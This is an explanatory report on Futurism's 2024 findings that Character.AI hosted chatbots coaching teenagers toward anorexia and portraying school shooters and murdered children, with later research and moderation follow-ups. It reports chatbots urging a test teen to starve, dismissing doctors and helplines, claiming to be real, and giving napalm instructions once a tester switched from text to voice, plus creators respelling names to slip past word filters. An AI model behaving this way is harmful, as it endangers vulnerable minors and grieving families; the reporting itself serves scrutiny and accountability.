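# Futurism's 2024 Reports on Character.AI Chatbots That Promoted Anorexia and Portrayed School Shooters

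## What was Character.AI in late 2024, and how did Futurism test it?

In late 2024 Character.AI was a chatbot service with a large, mostly young audience. Users talked with chatbot personas called characters, which were usually created by other users and ranged from anime heroes to a make-believe psychologist. In November 2024 the news site Futurism reported that some of these characters coached people in disordered eating. Futurism's *A Google-Backed AI Startup Is Hosting Chatbots Modeled After Real-Life School Shooters* (2024) followed in December and also described characters with the names of murdered children. The reporters accessed these characters through test accounts registered with a minor's age, to see what a minor would see.

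Character.AI had more than 20 million monthly users in October 2024, over half of them aged 24 or younger, according to press and web-traffic figures cited in *A Large-Scale Analysis of Public-Facing, Community-Built Chatbots on Character.AI* (Lee and Joseph, 2025). The average user spent more than an hour a day on the service.

### How a character worked

The company, Character Technologies, supplied the language model, which is software trained on large amounts of text to predict which words come next. Users made the characters by filling in a short form with a name and a greeting, the message that opens every chat. A short description appeared beside the name in listings. Users could also add a longer description of up to 500 characters and a "definition" of up to 32,000 characters, in which they could write whatever they liked.

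The creator could then make the character public. eSafety's *Character.AI*, a guide from Australia's online safety regulator, also describes this option. A public profile came up in searches and showed how many chats the character had drawn, and anyone with an account could chat with the character. An article in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported AI failures, describes a 2025 study by the research firm Graphika. According to the study, people with almost no experience of AI could build a persona in minutes on sites such as Character.AI, and some of the resulting personas were "anorexia coaches".

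Every reply after the creator's greeting came from the company's model, and the creator could not read the conversations. The Kentucky Attorney General (2026), in a lawsuit against the company, says the software predicts what the persona would say next from the persona's definition and the chat so far.

The model often had very little definition to predict from. Lee and Joseph collected about three million character pages between July 2024 and January 2025, a period that includes the months of Futurism's reporting. Only 33% of the characters had a long description and only 4% had a definition. For most characters, the model had only a name, a greeting and perhaps a subtitle, and it filled in the rest. A famous name, including that of a notorious killer, could shape much of the character by itself, since the model's training text may already have contained plenty about the person.

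So harmful text on Character.AI could come from either the persona or the model. A creator who describes a character as an anorexic diet coach is asking for replies that fit that description, but the model produced the reply and might have refused instead. Later research gives some evidence for both sources.

*Persistent Personas?* (2025) compared language models with an assigned persona to the same models without one. The models with a persona answered more unsafe requests in every category except discrimination. The gap was widest at the start of a conversation and shrank as refusals became more common.

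In *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations*, Juneja and Lomidze (2026) had simulated users talk to two neutral Character.AI characters, because the openly toxic characters in the catalogue could inflate any measured rate of harm. Across 1,586 exchanges, the neutral characters still gave harmful replies, which clustered when the simulated user was most at risk or most hostile. In one category of reply, 60.3% were harmful after the user voiced a risky intention, 56.1% after hostile aggression and 34.6% after a harmful belief.

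*Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (Liao, Lim and colleagues, 2026) came closer to a controlled comparison. It kept Character.AI's default model fixed and varied the character, using a best friend, a bully and a therapist. Each character held 120 conversations of 20 turns with simulated users in a suicidal crisis, and another language model marked the harmful behaviour. A conversation with at least five such marks counted as high-intensity harm. The best friend reached that level in 85.0% of conversations, the bully in 86.7% and the therapist in 92.5%. It's hard to attribute the harm to the persona, because the bully did slightly better than the therapist. The general-purpose chatbot Claude Sonnet 5 reached the same level in 10.0% of its conversations, so the test was not one that every system fails.

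Liao and colleagues' results are limited evidence about the chatbots Futurism tested, because they gathered their data in mid-2026, on a model that did not exist during Futurism's tests, and studied only suicidal crises. They also could not tell whether the failures came from the model's training or from instructions and product design that Character Technologies added, so "the model" here means the whole package the company supplied. Still, it seems fairly safe to conclude that a moderator who deletes a profile removes only the persona, and that the next creator who enters a similar description gets the same model.

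### The rules in late 2024

Character.AI's minimum age in the United States was 13, but users declared their own age and the company did not check it. Hwb, the Welsh government's education site, still described birth dates as unverified in a later guide, although the minimum age in Wales was 16. According to Futurism, Character.AI also offered no parental controls in November 2024.

The company's written rules on content were stricter. Its terms of service forbade material that glorified self-harm and named eating disorders as an example. They also banned "excessively violent" content, the promotion of terrorism or violent extremism, and impersonation. The ban on glorifying self-harm and suicide dated back to at least October 2023, so the company did not write these rules in response to the press.

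The rules applied more clearly to some characters than to others. A character that urges a teenager with a healthy weight to starve breaks the self-harm rule on any reading. A character that presents a school shooter as a sympathetic boyfriend is a less obvious case. Futurism argued that such characters seemed to fall under the rule on violent extremism. That is a reasonable reading of the terms, but it is the reporters' own, and the company did not answer their questions.

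The number of new characters made enforcement difficult. The company told Futurism that users created hundreds of thousands every day. It said its staff moderated them proactively and in response to user reports, using blocklists, or lists of words or names used to find or stop forbidden content.

Noam Shazeer and Daniel de Freitas started Character.AI in 2021 after leaving Google, which had declined to release their earlier chatbot. In the summer of 2024, Google put $2.7 billion into the company in a deal that brought both men back, along with about 30 of their employees.

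### The Setzer lawsuit and the first reports

Futurism's reports belong to a series by senior staff writer Maggie Harrison Dupré that followed the suicide of 14-year-old Sewell Setzer III in Florida. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character.AI over his death in October 2024. Tech Justice Law, which represents his parents, lists the company's founders and Google among the defendants. The suit alleges that characters sent the boy romantic messages and that no meaningful safeguard took effect when he expressed suicidal thoughts. ABC News' *An AI chatbot pushed a teen to kill himself* reported a broader accusation from Garcia's lawyers that the company had knowingly built an addictive product and aimed it at children. No court had tested these allegations when Dupré began the series.

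The company responded to the suit by promising a set of safety changes. One of these, already in place, was a notice that pointed users to a suicide hotline when they typed certain phrases. About a week later, Dupré's *After Teen's Suicide, Character.AI Is Still Hosting Dozens of Suicide-Themed Chatbots* reported how the notice worked in practice. The reporters started conversations with characters that advertised support for people in distress, and told them plainly that they were suicidal. The notice appeared three times in the first 16 conversations. When it appeared, the reporters could ignore it and keep chatting.

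Many of these characters claimed expertise in suicide prevention, but Dupré found no sign that a real expert had worked on any of them. One had a chat count of 1.5 million. Kelly Green, a suicide researcher at the University of Pennsylvania, reviewed the characters and the conversations and worried about the replies and about people having a space to rehearse suicidal thoughts without supervision. The company declined to answer the reporters' questions, though the notice began to appear for more phrases after it received them. Every profile the reporters had found was still up at publication.

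The figure of three in 16 comes from a small, hand-picked set of conversations, so it can't be treated as a failure rate for the service. It is still the closest thing to a measured rate in this part of the series, since the reports on eating disorders and school shooters include no comparable figure.

Futurism's *Kid-Friendly AI Platform Character.AI Is Hosting Pedophile Bots That Groom Users* (2024) appeared in mid-November and described characters that groomed users who had said they were underage. The eating-disorder report appeared on 25 November. The AI Incident Database's *Victims of school shootings* page dates the school-shooter case to 17 December.

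### How the reporters worked

Futurism's reporters began by searching Character.AI. All the eating-disorder characters they named were public and came up under simple keywords. For the December report, the reporters also went through the profile of a creator with more than 20 public characters, almost all of them young murderers, and monitored what the homepage recommended to their account.

Futurism's reporters searched and chatted as minors, using an account age of 16 for the first report and 14 for the second. With at least one of the diet-coaching characters, they also gave the age in the chat, so the replies can't be excused on the grounds that the age appeared only in the account data.

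Futurism gave the diet-coach chatbots a height and weight at the low end of the healthy range and a target weight well below it, to see whether this would draw any objection. In chats with the school-shooter characters, it typed explicit statements of intent to attack classmates, to see whether the platform would intervene.

The reporters then consulted outside experts. Kendrin Sonneville, who researches eating-disorder prevention at the University of Michigan, read transcripts of the conversations, and Alexis Conasan, a psychologist who treats eating disorders in New York, reviewed screenshots. For the December report, the reporters interviewed Peter Langman, a psychologist who studies school shooters. He commented on the risk in general, and the article does not say that he read the chats. The reporters chose the material that the experts judged.

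Last, the reporters contacted the company and watched what happened. In November they sent a list of characters and detailed questions. In December they flagged some characters but left out others, including two of five that one creator had modelled on the same killer. Whether or not they planned it, the omission provided a rough control. If only the listed characters disappeared, the company had acted on the list without looking for others.

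### What this method can and cannot establish

Character.AI's own terms already prohibited promoting eating disorders, so a handful of transcripts is enough, without further statistics, to show that banned content was live and open to a self-declared 16-year-old. One conversation proves that a character existed and that this user could talk to it. A keyword search that turns up several such characters proves that they were easy to find.

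The reports include no comparison with an adult account, so they don't show whether Character.AI treated minors differently at the time. They show only that any difference in treatment did not keep these characters away from minors. Each conversation was also run only once, and a language model can reply differently to the same message, so the transcripts don't show how often the model would respond the same way. Because the reporters sought out characters with alarming profiles, their chats also don't show how much of the harm came from the persona and how much from the model.

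The reports don't reliably show how common such characters were. Futurism wrote that its main examples were not outliers, and it found more of them, but it had no total to compare them with. Lee and Joseph had something like a total, and they judged that the great majority of Character.AI was fairly benign fan fiction. Their judgment is useful context but a weak rebuttal to Futurism, because their method for finding themes only picked up clusters of at least 250 similar greetings. A few dozen pro-ana characters (the online shorthand for content that promotes anorexia as a goal or a way of life) could have been in the data without appearing as a theme.

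Chat counts are the only evidence of how widely the characters were used, and they are weak evidence. The median character in Lee and Joseph's sample had 373 chats, and about 1.6% of characters accounted for more than 80% of all interactions. Several characters in Futurism's reports had thousands or tens of thousands of chats, well above the median but far below the top, where one video-game character had 457 million. Chat counts don't show how many people used a character or how old they were. Futurism, for example, read a figure on one creator's profile as 244,500 chats by that user alone.

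The reporters invented the only teenager in these conversations, so the tests could not show how the characters affected real users. Sonneville expected harm because studies link exposure to older kinds of pro-anorexia material with disordered eating and worse body image, and because a chatbot delivers such material in a continuing personal conversation. She also cautioned that researchers had not yet studied the effects of these chatbots well.

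## What did the reporters find?

In November, Futurism found characters that told a user who presented as a 16-year-old of healthy weight to eat far too little and lose weight. In December, it found characters that portrayed school shooters as boyfriends and child murder victims as angels. A user who gave their age as 14 could access all of these December characters. Evidence of harm to users has to come from other research, much of which tests chatbots rather than the people who use them.

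### Characters about eating disorders

The most explicit characters were coaches. "4n4 Coach", named after a disguised spelling of "ana", greeted users by saying it would make them skinny. It had more than 13,900 chats. When the reporters gave it a goal that would have left them dangerously underweight, it told them they were on the right path and that it would accept no excuses. It then recommended hard daily exercise and a diet of half to two thirds of the average calories US guidelines recommend for girls aged 14 to 18. Another character, which Futurism did not name, suggested little more than a third of that average.

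The clearest exchange was with a chatbot called "Ana", whose public profile included the word "anorexic". In its greeting, Ana promised to plan the user's meals and exercise, and demanded obedience. It asked for the user's age, height, weight and goal weight. The reporters, posing as a 16-year-old, gave a height and weight at the low end of the healthy range. Ana replied with their body mass index and said they should not stay there. When the reporters asked whether the figure was too high, Ana said yes, and that it should definitely be lower.

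Ana's own reply included the figure that showed the weight was healthy, so missing information can't explain that answer. The model followed the role it had been given, and no safeguard stopped it. In another chat, Ana gave advice that would have hidden the diet from the user's family.

Futurism also objected to characters that romanticised illness. "Eijiro Kirishima", modelled on an anime hero, opened with a scene in which he was dating a user with binge eating disorder. "Archie" discovered that the user had relapsed and pulled them into an embrace. This part of the story is weaker, because Futurism quotes only the set-ups and reports no dangerous advice from either character. Lee and Joseph found a group of Character.AI greetings in which someone catches the user self-harming and comforts them. They called the theme possibly alarming, but also thought users might be looking for support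 they could not get elsewhere. Either reading could fit Archie, because a sick teenager might find some comfort in the scene or might learn from it that a relapse earns affection.

Other characters claimed expertise in eating disorders. "Streamer bf comfort", a "virtual boyfriend" with more than 2,600 chats, supposedly specialised in supporting people who had one. When the reporters said they were thinking of calling a helpline, it told them not to, because only it could help. When they asked about seeing a doctor, it replied that doctors knew nothing about eating disorders and would harm them. Other self-described experts offered diet advice and calorie limits instead of directing users to professional help. These characters may in one respect be more dangerous than coaches such as "4n4 Coach", whose purpose is obvious, because people who open a comfort character may be looking for a way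 out of the illness.

Psychiatric Times' *Chatbots Are Dangerous for Eating Disorders* (2025) quoted the remark about doctors as an example of what dozens of Character.AI bots did. Futurism had attributed it to a single character and did not say how many others there were.

### Characters about school shootings

The December story covered a wider range of material. Some of the "characters" were scenes, including one that opened with the user and a terrified friend listening to footsteps in a school corridor after a gunshot. Many worked like games in which the user had to survive an attack, and they often described specific weapons and classmates' injuries. Others re-created the massacres at Sandy Hook, Uvalde, Columbine and Belgrade. Their titles were often vague, such as "Texas School", but real victims' names appeared once the user joined the chat.

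Characters modelled on the killers themselves were often friendly. One creator described a Columbine killer as a specialist in support for depression, anxiety and schizophrenia. Another presented his accomplice as a gentle romantic partner who liked cuddling. A single creator had made more than 20 such characters, including five versions of the man who killed 20 children and six staff at Sandy Hook. The most popular had over 27,000 chats. In one version he played a dancing game in an arcade, and in another the user was his babysitter.

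This creator's profile stated that the characters served "educational and historical purposes", but Futurism reported that they appeared as siblings, online friends and "besties" in scenes that didn't explain the killings or their consequences. The creator had also called a man who murdered six people in California in 2014 "the perfect gentleman", a phrase that echoes the killer's manifesto. A conversation with a historical killer could in principle teach a user something, but a role-play about babysitting one seems unlikely to. Gizmodo's *Character.ai Lets Users Role Play With Chatbots Based on School Shooters* also rejected the educational claim, based on Futurism's findings rather than its own tests.

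Futurism attributed the 244,500 chats on this creator's profile to the creator personally, but Gizmodo credited more than 200,000 chats to the creator's characters. Gizmodo's reading is more plausible because one person would have needed to start over 160 chats a day since the company's founding in 2021 to reach that figure. Twenty characters with thousands or tens of thousands of chats each could easily reach it.

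Other characters portrayed victims, including children and teenagers killed at Sandy Hook, Columbine, Robb Elementary School in Uvalde and a school in Belgrade. Creators often used the victims' full names, photographs and details of their lives. Some of these characters were "ghosts" or "angels" that told the user where they had died and how old they had been. Others cast the user as the dead child's friend, teacher, parent or love interest. The youngest victim Futurism found was six years old, and that child's character had nearly 16,000 chats. Using a murdered child's name and face can hurt the family even if the character has no effect on the user.

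Using the account with a stated age of 14, the reporters opened every school-shooter character they tried, and the platform did not intervene. The homepage then began to recommend more of them. One portrayed a Columbine killer and had over 157,400 chats, about 420 times the median in Lee and Joseph's sample. Its profile named the massacre and his guns. Because the reporters were already looking at such characters, the recommendations show that the site could direct an interested 14-year-old to more of them, but not what a new user of that age would have seen.

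The reporters also typed that they wanted to kill their classmates and to shoot up the school, and the service flagged neither statement. Character.AI did have a notice for users who mentioned suicide, though it appeared unreliably. Futurism does not report how the characters replied to the threats, so it is unclear whether any of them encouraged an attack.

### Do eating-disorder chatbots harm the people who use them?

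Kendrin Sonneville, the Michigan researcher who read the transcripts, called them disturbing. She was especially worried about the likely audience, because people who look for such characters are "probably already at high risk". The replies could make disordered thinking seem normal to them or give them ideas for more harmful behaviour.

Alexis Conasan, the New York psychologist, was also concerned about characters whose creators mean well. She said that diet advice many people consider healthy can harm someone with an eating disorder, who needs treatment from a trained professional. Both women's opinions are informed predictions, based on their knowledge of the illness and, in Sonneville's case, on research into older media.

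Winecoff and Klyman (2025), in *From Symptoms to Systems*, tried to set out how the harm might happen. Amy Winecoff works at the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil society group in Washington, and Kevin Klyman at Stanford University. They interviewed 15 clinicians, researchers and advocates and grouped the answers into seven risks:

- general advice on diet and health
- encouragement of disordered behaviour
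- help with hiding symptoms
- "thinspiration", meaning images or text that glorify thinness
- reinforcement of negative beliefs about oneself
- excessive attention to the body
- narrow ideas about who gets eating disorders

The study cites the coaches Futurism reported on as examples of chatbots that encourage disordered eating. Much of its new material is about less obviously harmful replies, and the experts agree with Conasan about these. Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, a psychologist at Washington University in St. Louis, said that a reply can match official guidelines and still be wrong for this group. A chatbot usually can't tell who is asking. Clinicians notice tone, history and body language, and may respond to the anxiety behind a question about food instead of answering it.

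Nandini Datta of Stanford thought that young people who use chatbots to support dangerous dieting might become ill faster than those who don't, but Winecoff and Klyman say they have no evidence of how common or severe any of these risks are. They also chose not to interview people about their own experience of eating disorders, partly because the discussion might have been harmful.

In *Food Noise & False Safety*, Pucci, Hemendinger and colleagues (2026) tested three small, openly available models with 11,712 prompts that combined statements about a user with requests for food advice. A clinician on the team rated a sample of 268 replies. Up to about 30% of the replies to neutral requests were unsafe, rising to 68.2% in risky contexts. None of the models consistently refused when any advice would have been unsafe. The prompts did not ask the models to play an anorexic coach, so ordinary assistants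 can also give unsafe food advice, though none of the three was Character.AI's model.

*Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* gives Futurism's complaint about romantic and comforting characters more support than Futurism's own quotations do. Its main test was of Replika, another companion app, and the simulated users included two with eating disorders. Of Replika's replies to those two, 26.6% were harmful, compared with 7.3% for simulated users with anxiety. All the harmful replies to the two users with eating disorders were supportive ones that echoed or validated what the user had said. When the user stated a risky plan, 74.3% of supportive replies were harmful. In one case, Replika praised a user for taking responsibility and promised to support a plan to go without food. The paper also reports an overall harmful rate of 35.7% for Character.AI,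 but that figure combines eating disorders with depression, anxiety, trauma and misogynistic beliefs.

*Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (2025) also found that chatbots endorsed restrictive eating in simulated conversations. It sorted harmful replies into groups, two of which, totaling 6,535 replies, promoted strict control of food. These replies came from several developers' models, and GPT-5 produced 31.7% of the smaller group. The figures describe the make-up of the groups, not how often the models failed. Like the other tests, this one involved no real patients.

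The studies of real patients concern chatbots that were meant to help. In *Private yet Social* (2025), Choi, Kim, Park and colleagues observed 26 patients for ten days as they used a chatbot designed for eating disorders. Winecoff and Klyman report that the patients valued a place to talk without judgement and trusted the chatbot highly, even though it sometimes supported dieting or drew attention to weight. According to Psychiatric Times, none of the patients questioned its mistakes. This makes Sonneville's concern more credible, because bad advice is more dangerous to someone who accepts it. But ten days of observation can't establish that the chatbot made anyone's illness worse.

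Two longer-running research projects found benefits. *Collective Voice* (2025) describes a chatbot based on cognitive behavioural therapy that reduced risk factors, such as excessive concern about weight, in high-risk women over six months. *Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Nutrition* describes a randomised trial of Therabot, a chatbot that more than 70 specialists had helped to refine. Eating-disorder symptoms fell more in people who used it for four weeks than in people on a waiting list, and the difference remained at the eight-week follow-up.

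So a conversation with software can change the symptoms of an eating disorder. It can probably make them worse as well as better, but this is an inference, and testing it by assigning patients to talk to "Ana" would be unethical.

Tessa, a support chatbot from the US National Eating Disorders Association, is a reason not to assume that other software would produce the same good results. Winecoff and Klyman explain that Tessa was designed to give a limited set of prewritten replies and at first received positive feedback. Its technology provider then switched it to a generative model without the association's knowledge. Tessa began to give weight-loss advice, and the association shut it down in 2023.

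### Could chats with killers lead to violence?

Peter Langman, the psychologist who studies school shooters, did not think that such a chat would cause an attack. He compared it with violent games and films, which experts do not generally regard as a root cause of mass murder. But he was concerned that a person already moving towards violence might take a chatbot's encouragement, or even its indifference, as "tacit permission", which "may lower the threshold". On this view, the lack of response to the reporters' threats could matter even if no character urged them on. Langman also worried that such an immersive service takes time away from friends, sports and other ordinary activities.

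*You Talkin' to Me?* (Allen, 2025), which deals directly with Character.AI's murderer chatbots, reaches a similar conclusion. Allen treats them as a new form of "dark fandom", the long-standing fascination with notorious criminals, and suspects that many users are just curious. Allen sees no reason to believe that these chats generally lead directly to violence, but argues that a chatbot is riskier than a film for a few very vulnerable people because it adapts to its user and can affirm a delusion. This mechanism is plausible, but Allen supports it with individual cases, not rates. In the best-known case, a man who planned to kill Queen Elizabeth II in 2021 believed that his AI girlfriend was an angel, but that chatbot was not modelled on a killer.

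Better evidence about people who admire killers comes from outside Character.AI. *Memetic violence* (2025), from the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), examines an online fandom called the True Crime Community. ISD uses the name for people who obsess over mass killers, not for true crime fans in general. In an April 2026 update, ISD linked the fandom to at least nine attacks and 16 disrupted plots since the start of 2024. Its analysts based most of these links on material about earlier killers that the suspects had shared or created.

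This evidence is about real people and real attacks, but it starts with the attackers, so it can't show what share of fans become violent. ISD notes that many fans openly beg others not to attack. It doesn't discuss chatbots, but it observes that fans are more likely to take inspiration from killers who seem misunderstood, bullied or lonely. The gentle, supportive Columbine characters that Futurism found encouraged much the same sympathy.

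*True Crime Community*, a 2026 article from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, divides the same subculture into ordinary interest in crime, fandom, and small violent groups. The fandom stage includes fan fiction and imagined relationships with killers, so Character.AI's chatbots that play school shooters as boyfriends would fit there. Several school shooters had passed through that stage before planning an attack, but according to the article, it does not inevitably lead to violence. The article also examines posts on the social network Tumblr in late 2025 in which fans introduced themselves. Most gave an age under 18, and many said they were between 13 and 16. Those ages are close to the ones on Futurism's test accounts, but this doesn't show that the same teenagers used both sites.

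Estimates of the violence also depend on whom researchers count as a member. The West Point researchers list 21 attacks and plots for 2024 and 2025. ADL's *True Crime Community (TCC)* leaves out the people who attacked a San Diego mosque in May 2026, who appear to have known the subculture well but did not identify as part of it.

In one of the attacks, on 16 December 2024, a 15-year-old girl killed two people at a school in Madison, Wisconsin. The AI Incident Database dates Futurism's story to the next day. ISD found that the girl had been active in the fandom's forums, but its account draws no connection to Character.AI.

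The closest evidence to a direct link between chatbots and violence is second-hand. Allen cites Matt Kriner, director of the Institute for Countering Digital Extremism, as saying that would-be attackers had re-created the Columbine killers as chatbots and talked to them. Allen doesn't name the service or say how many people did this. The would-be attackers may have decided on violence before the chats began.

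## What did Character.AI remove, and did the characters return?

Character.AI usually deleted the characters that reporters pointed out and left similar ones online. Characters modelled on school shooters were still easy to find in March 2026, more than a year after Futurism first described them. None of the later checks tracked individual profiles after deletion, so it's often unclear whether a character had come back, was new or had never been deleted.

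### What went and what stayed

The company answered Futurism's November questions through a crisis PR firm, which thanked the reporters for their list and promised that the company would remove any characters on it that broke the terms of service. "4n4 Coach" and "Ana" then disappeared. Futurism reported that other characters on the list stayed up but didn't say which, so some may have been borderline cases like the comforting "Archie". The reporters found a clearer case, "Anna", still live. Its name was one letter different from the deleted "Ana", and it greeted users by promising to make them skinny.

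In December the company did not reply to Futurism, but it disabled the three Sandy Hook killer characters listed in the reporters' email. The two that the reporters had left out stayed online, as did the creator's account and its many other characters based on real killers. Five characters are a very small sample, but the result suggests that the company acted only on the list it was given.

Futurism saw no sign that Character.AI had acted against characters that used the full names and photographs of murdered children, although the company's terms banned impersonation. Earlier in 2024, the company had deleted a character in the likeness of Jennifer Crecente, a murdered teenager, and apologised after her family discovered it. According to Fortune (2025), the BBC also found characters of two dead British teenagers, Brianna Ghey and Molly Russell, in 2024. Fortune itself had reported on characters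 based on Sewell Setzer, whose mother was suing the company.

In January 2025, Forbes' *Character.AI Faces Scrutiny Over School Shooter Chatbots* (2025) printed a fuller answer from the company, which said that the characters in Futurism's article were gone and that the users who created them had broken its terms. Futurism had argued that a sympathetic school shooter character broke the rules, and the company now agreed, though it didn't say which rule. It didn't mention similar characters or suspending their creators, and Forbes does not report checking the removals.

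### Were there too many characters to check?

The company's main defence was the number of new characters it had to moderate. It repeated to Forbes, almost word for word, what it had told Futurism in November about its blocklists and the hundreds of thousands of new characters created each day. That volume was a real obstacle. If moderators spent 30 seconds on each of 200,000 new characters, checking one day's characters would take about 200 people working eight-hour shifts, so software has to choose which profiles a person looks at.

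Software can easily detect a killer's full name, and Character.AI could have typed the names into its own search box. A person would still have needed to check the matches, since a history lesson might use the same name, but there would not have been many.

Graphika's *Character Flaws* gives an idea of the number. Its analysts searched five character services, including Character.AI, for a sample of keywords related to violent extremism, and looked at characters that were active on 31 January 2025. All five services had characters impersonating real extremists, a category that included mass shooters. The analysts found no more than 50 hateful or extremist characters on any one service. These counts are minimums, because a sample of keywords will miss some characters. But even if the analysts missed nine out of ten, one moderator spending 30 seconds on each could have reviewed all 500 in about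 four hours.

So the volume argument is weak for school shooters but stronger for anorexia coaches, which have no famous name to search for. "Ana" is also a common first name, and a filter on "eating disorder" would catch characters meant for people in recovery. But the deleted "Ana" had the word "anorexic" in its public profile, so a search for obvious terms would have found at least that character.

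TechRadar's *Character.AI won't let its chatbots get romantic with teenagers anymore* reported that around the same time, the company had also begun removing characters that imitated copyrighted and trademarked ones, though the purge was incomplete. Rights holders may have supplied the names, but the purge suggests that the company could act against a whole category when it chose to.

The company also pointed to its disclaimer, which told users in every chat to treat what the character said as fiction. *AI Risk Assessment* (2025), by Common Sense Media, a US non-profit that reviews technology for families, found that the warning was easy to ignore and that its testers stopped noticing it. A second warning, against relying on the replies as fact or advice, appeared only if users clicked a small arrow, which the testers discovered while writing up their results. Despite the disclaimer, characters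 told every test account more than once that they were real.

A more visible disclaimer would not have solved the problem Futurism described. A teenager who knows that "Ana" is software can still follow the diet it recommends, and a "fiction" label does little for parents who find their murdered child's face on a chatbot.

### Why deleting a list leaves copies

If the company deleted a profile but left the creator's account open, the creator could recreate the character within minutes. Similar characters made by other users stayed up.

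A blocklist can stop exact repeats, but creators can change the spelling, as with "4n4". Graphika saw creators alter the name of a man accused of murdering a health-insurance executive and use his picture to identify the character. It judged that such respellings were almost certainly meant to get past word filters. Some users also searched for characters through outside catalogues, where terms the service might block still worked.

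A character is useful to its creator only if the model can recognize the role it is meant to play, so a disguise that gets past a word list usually still leaves the role clear to the model. Checking the characters' replies should therefore catch some coaches that checking names would miss.

The demand also came from outside Character.AI. According to Graphika, online communities devoted to eating disorders, self-harm and true crime were well established before they took up chatbots. People discussed anorexia coaches mostly on X and Tumblr, and mainly in connection with Character.AI. One Tumblr post gave detailed instructions for building a coach, and the instructions remained available when Character.AI deleted a profile.

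Graphika's examples suggest that the November removals had changed little. Two months later, the characters live on Character.AI included "Disordered Ana", with over 3,000 chats, and "Ed coach", with over 5,000. Another, which insulted users to stop them eating, had over 15,000 chats, more than "4n4 Coach" had when Futurism found it. Graphika doesn't say when these characters first appeared, so they may have survived the November review rather than replaced the characters it removed.

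Suspending creators would have achieved more than deleting individual profiles. In December, suspending one creator could have removed more than 20 characters based on young killers. A suspended creator could open another account, but would have to rebuild the characters, and their chat counts would restart at zero.

### New limits for minors

Most of the safety changes the company announced from December 2024 onwards concerned users under 18. It introduced a separate model for teenagers and limited which characters they could find. RetailWire quoted the company as saying the model was meant to reduce "sensitive or suggestive content". Along with its January statement to Forbes, the company promised to narrow minors' access to topics such as crime and violence.

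Protect Young Eyes, a guide to apps for parents, quotes the policy behind this. Filters removed characters on sensitive or mature topics from the teenage catalogue, and the company would also block such a character for teenagers if someone reported it. So the filters depended on reports to correct their mistakes, and the policy included no promise to block reported characters for adults.

The company apparently went further while facing two lawsuits over the welfare of minors. Harrison Dupré reported in *Character.AI Restricts Minors from Interacting With Bots Based on Real People* that under-18s could no longer talk to some of the most popular characters, including versions of Elon Musk and Selena Gomez. If the restriction applied to all real people, it would also cover characters based on real killers.

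On 3 February 2025, Futurism's *Character.AI Says It's Made Huge Changes to Protect Underage Users* reported that, despite these protections, the company had emailed an account registered to a 14-year-old and invited the user to chat with a character based on a school shooting in Serbia. After Futurism asked about the character, the company deactivated it but left related profiles online, as it had in December. Kentucky later cited the episode in its lawsuit.

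The email is more troubling than the search results because the user didn't have to look for anything. An automated system selected school shooting content to promote to a child, weeks after the company promised to keep such material away from minors. If this was the account the reporters used in December, its history may have influenced the selection, but a working filter should have stopped the email anyway.

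In March 2025 the company added Parental Insights, a weekly report for parents on a teenager's activity. According to Common Sense Media, it listed the teenager's average time per day, the characters they talked to most and the time spent with each. The report could alert a parent to heavy use, but it would reveal less about the conversations, especially with characters whose names were as vague as "Texas School".

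All these limits depended on identifying minors, but in April 2025 Character.AI still relied on the age that users entered. A 14-year-old who claimed to be an adult got the adult model and catalogue.

The company went much further in October 2025, when it said that by 25 November it would identify users under 18 and stop them from having open-ended chats with characters. Until then it would limit them to two hours a day, gradually reducing the limit to zero. It planned to identify them using its own age-assurance model and outside technology. The company said it was responding to concerns from regulators, safety experts and parents. Matthew Bergman, a lawyer for several families suing the company, said in Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* that in 30 years of litigation he had never seen a company "take responsibility in this manner".

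For minors whom the service correctly identified, this would work better than the earlier filters because it didn't depend on a filter recognising dangerous characters. But it did not remove those characters for everyone else. Fortune reported that earlier that month the Bureau of Investigative Journalism had found a character based on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein that had logged more than 3,000 conversations.

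### What did outside testers find?

Common Sense Media's assessment, dated 10 April 2025, tested the new protections most directly. With guidance from two doctors at a Stanford mental health lab, its testers used accounts modelled on teenagers and adults to talk to characters. In text chats, the teenage accounts received many refusals. When a message clearly suggested self-harm, the tester generally got a suicide hotline or another appropriate response. Common Sense Media published examples rather than a rate, so this result can't be compared properly with the three notices Futurism recorded in 16 conversations in October 2024, although it sounds better.

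Protections were much weaker in voice chats, and for some testers they seemed to vanish. One character engaged in sexual role-play with an account whose user had said they were 14. In another test, the text filter blocked a request for instructions on making napalm, but the character gave them once the tester switched to voice. Common Sense Media rated the risk "unacceptable" and advised against any use by under-18s.

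It also described an older case of the pattern Futurism had found. In 2023, journalists reported fascist characters on the site, many based on Adolf Hitler and Saddam Hussein. The company removed the ones the journalists named, but in 2025 Common Sense Media easily found similar ones.

In 2025, researchers from ParentsTogether Action, a US parents' group, recorded 669 harmful replies in 50 hours of conversation with 50 characters, or about one every four and a half minutes. They counted each harmful reply separately, so a single conversation could add many to the total.

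In March 2026, CNN and the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, published a test of ten mainstream chatbots. Testers asked for help with attacks ranging from religious bombings to school shootings. Futurism reported that nine of the ten did not reliably discourage would-be attackers, and that Character.AI's characters helped with questions about targets and weapons 83.3% of the time. Futurism called Character.AI the worst offender but gave no comparable rate for the others.

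That figure measures whether chatbots would help plan violence, not how many school-shooter characters the site hosted. A chatbot can fail such a test without playing a killer. DeepSeek, a general-purpose Chinese model, told the testers "happy (and safe) shooting!" A character could also refuse to discuss weapons and still present a murderer as a loving boyfriend.

CNN also looked for such characters and found several, including one based on the Uvalde killer that used a mirror selfie he had taken. Futurism ran its own keyword search and again found characters based on the Sandy Hook and Columbine killers, along with at least eight others. One account had 24 characters based on real killers, all with the killers' names and pictures. A version of one Columbine killer was described as "full of love", and another school shooter as "caring, sweet and violent". Futurism doesn't say whether this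 account belonged to the creator it had reported in 2024.

At least one of these characters was certainly new, because it portrayed the gunman who attacked an adult education centre in Sweden in February 2025, after the company had told Forbes that such characters broke its rules. Futurism doesn't give the age on the account it searched with, so its findings don't show that minors could still chat with these characters after the November 2025 ban.

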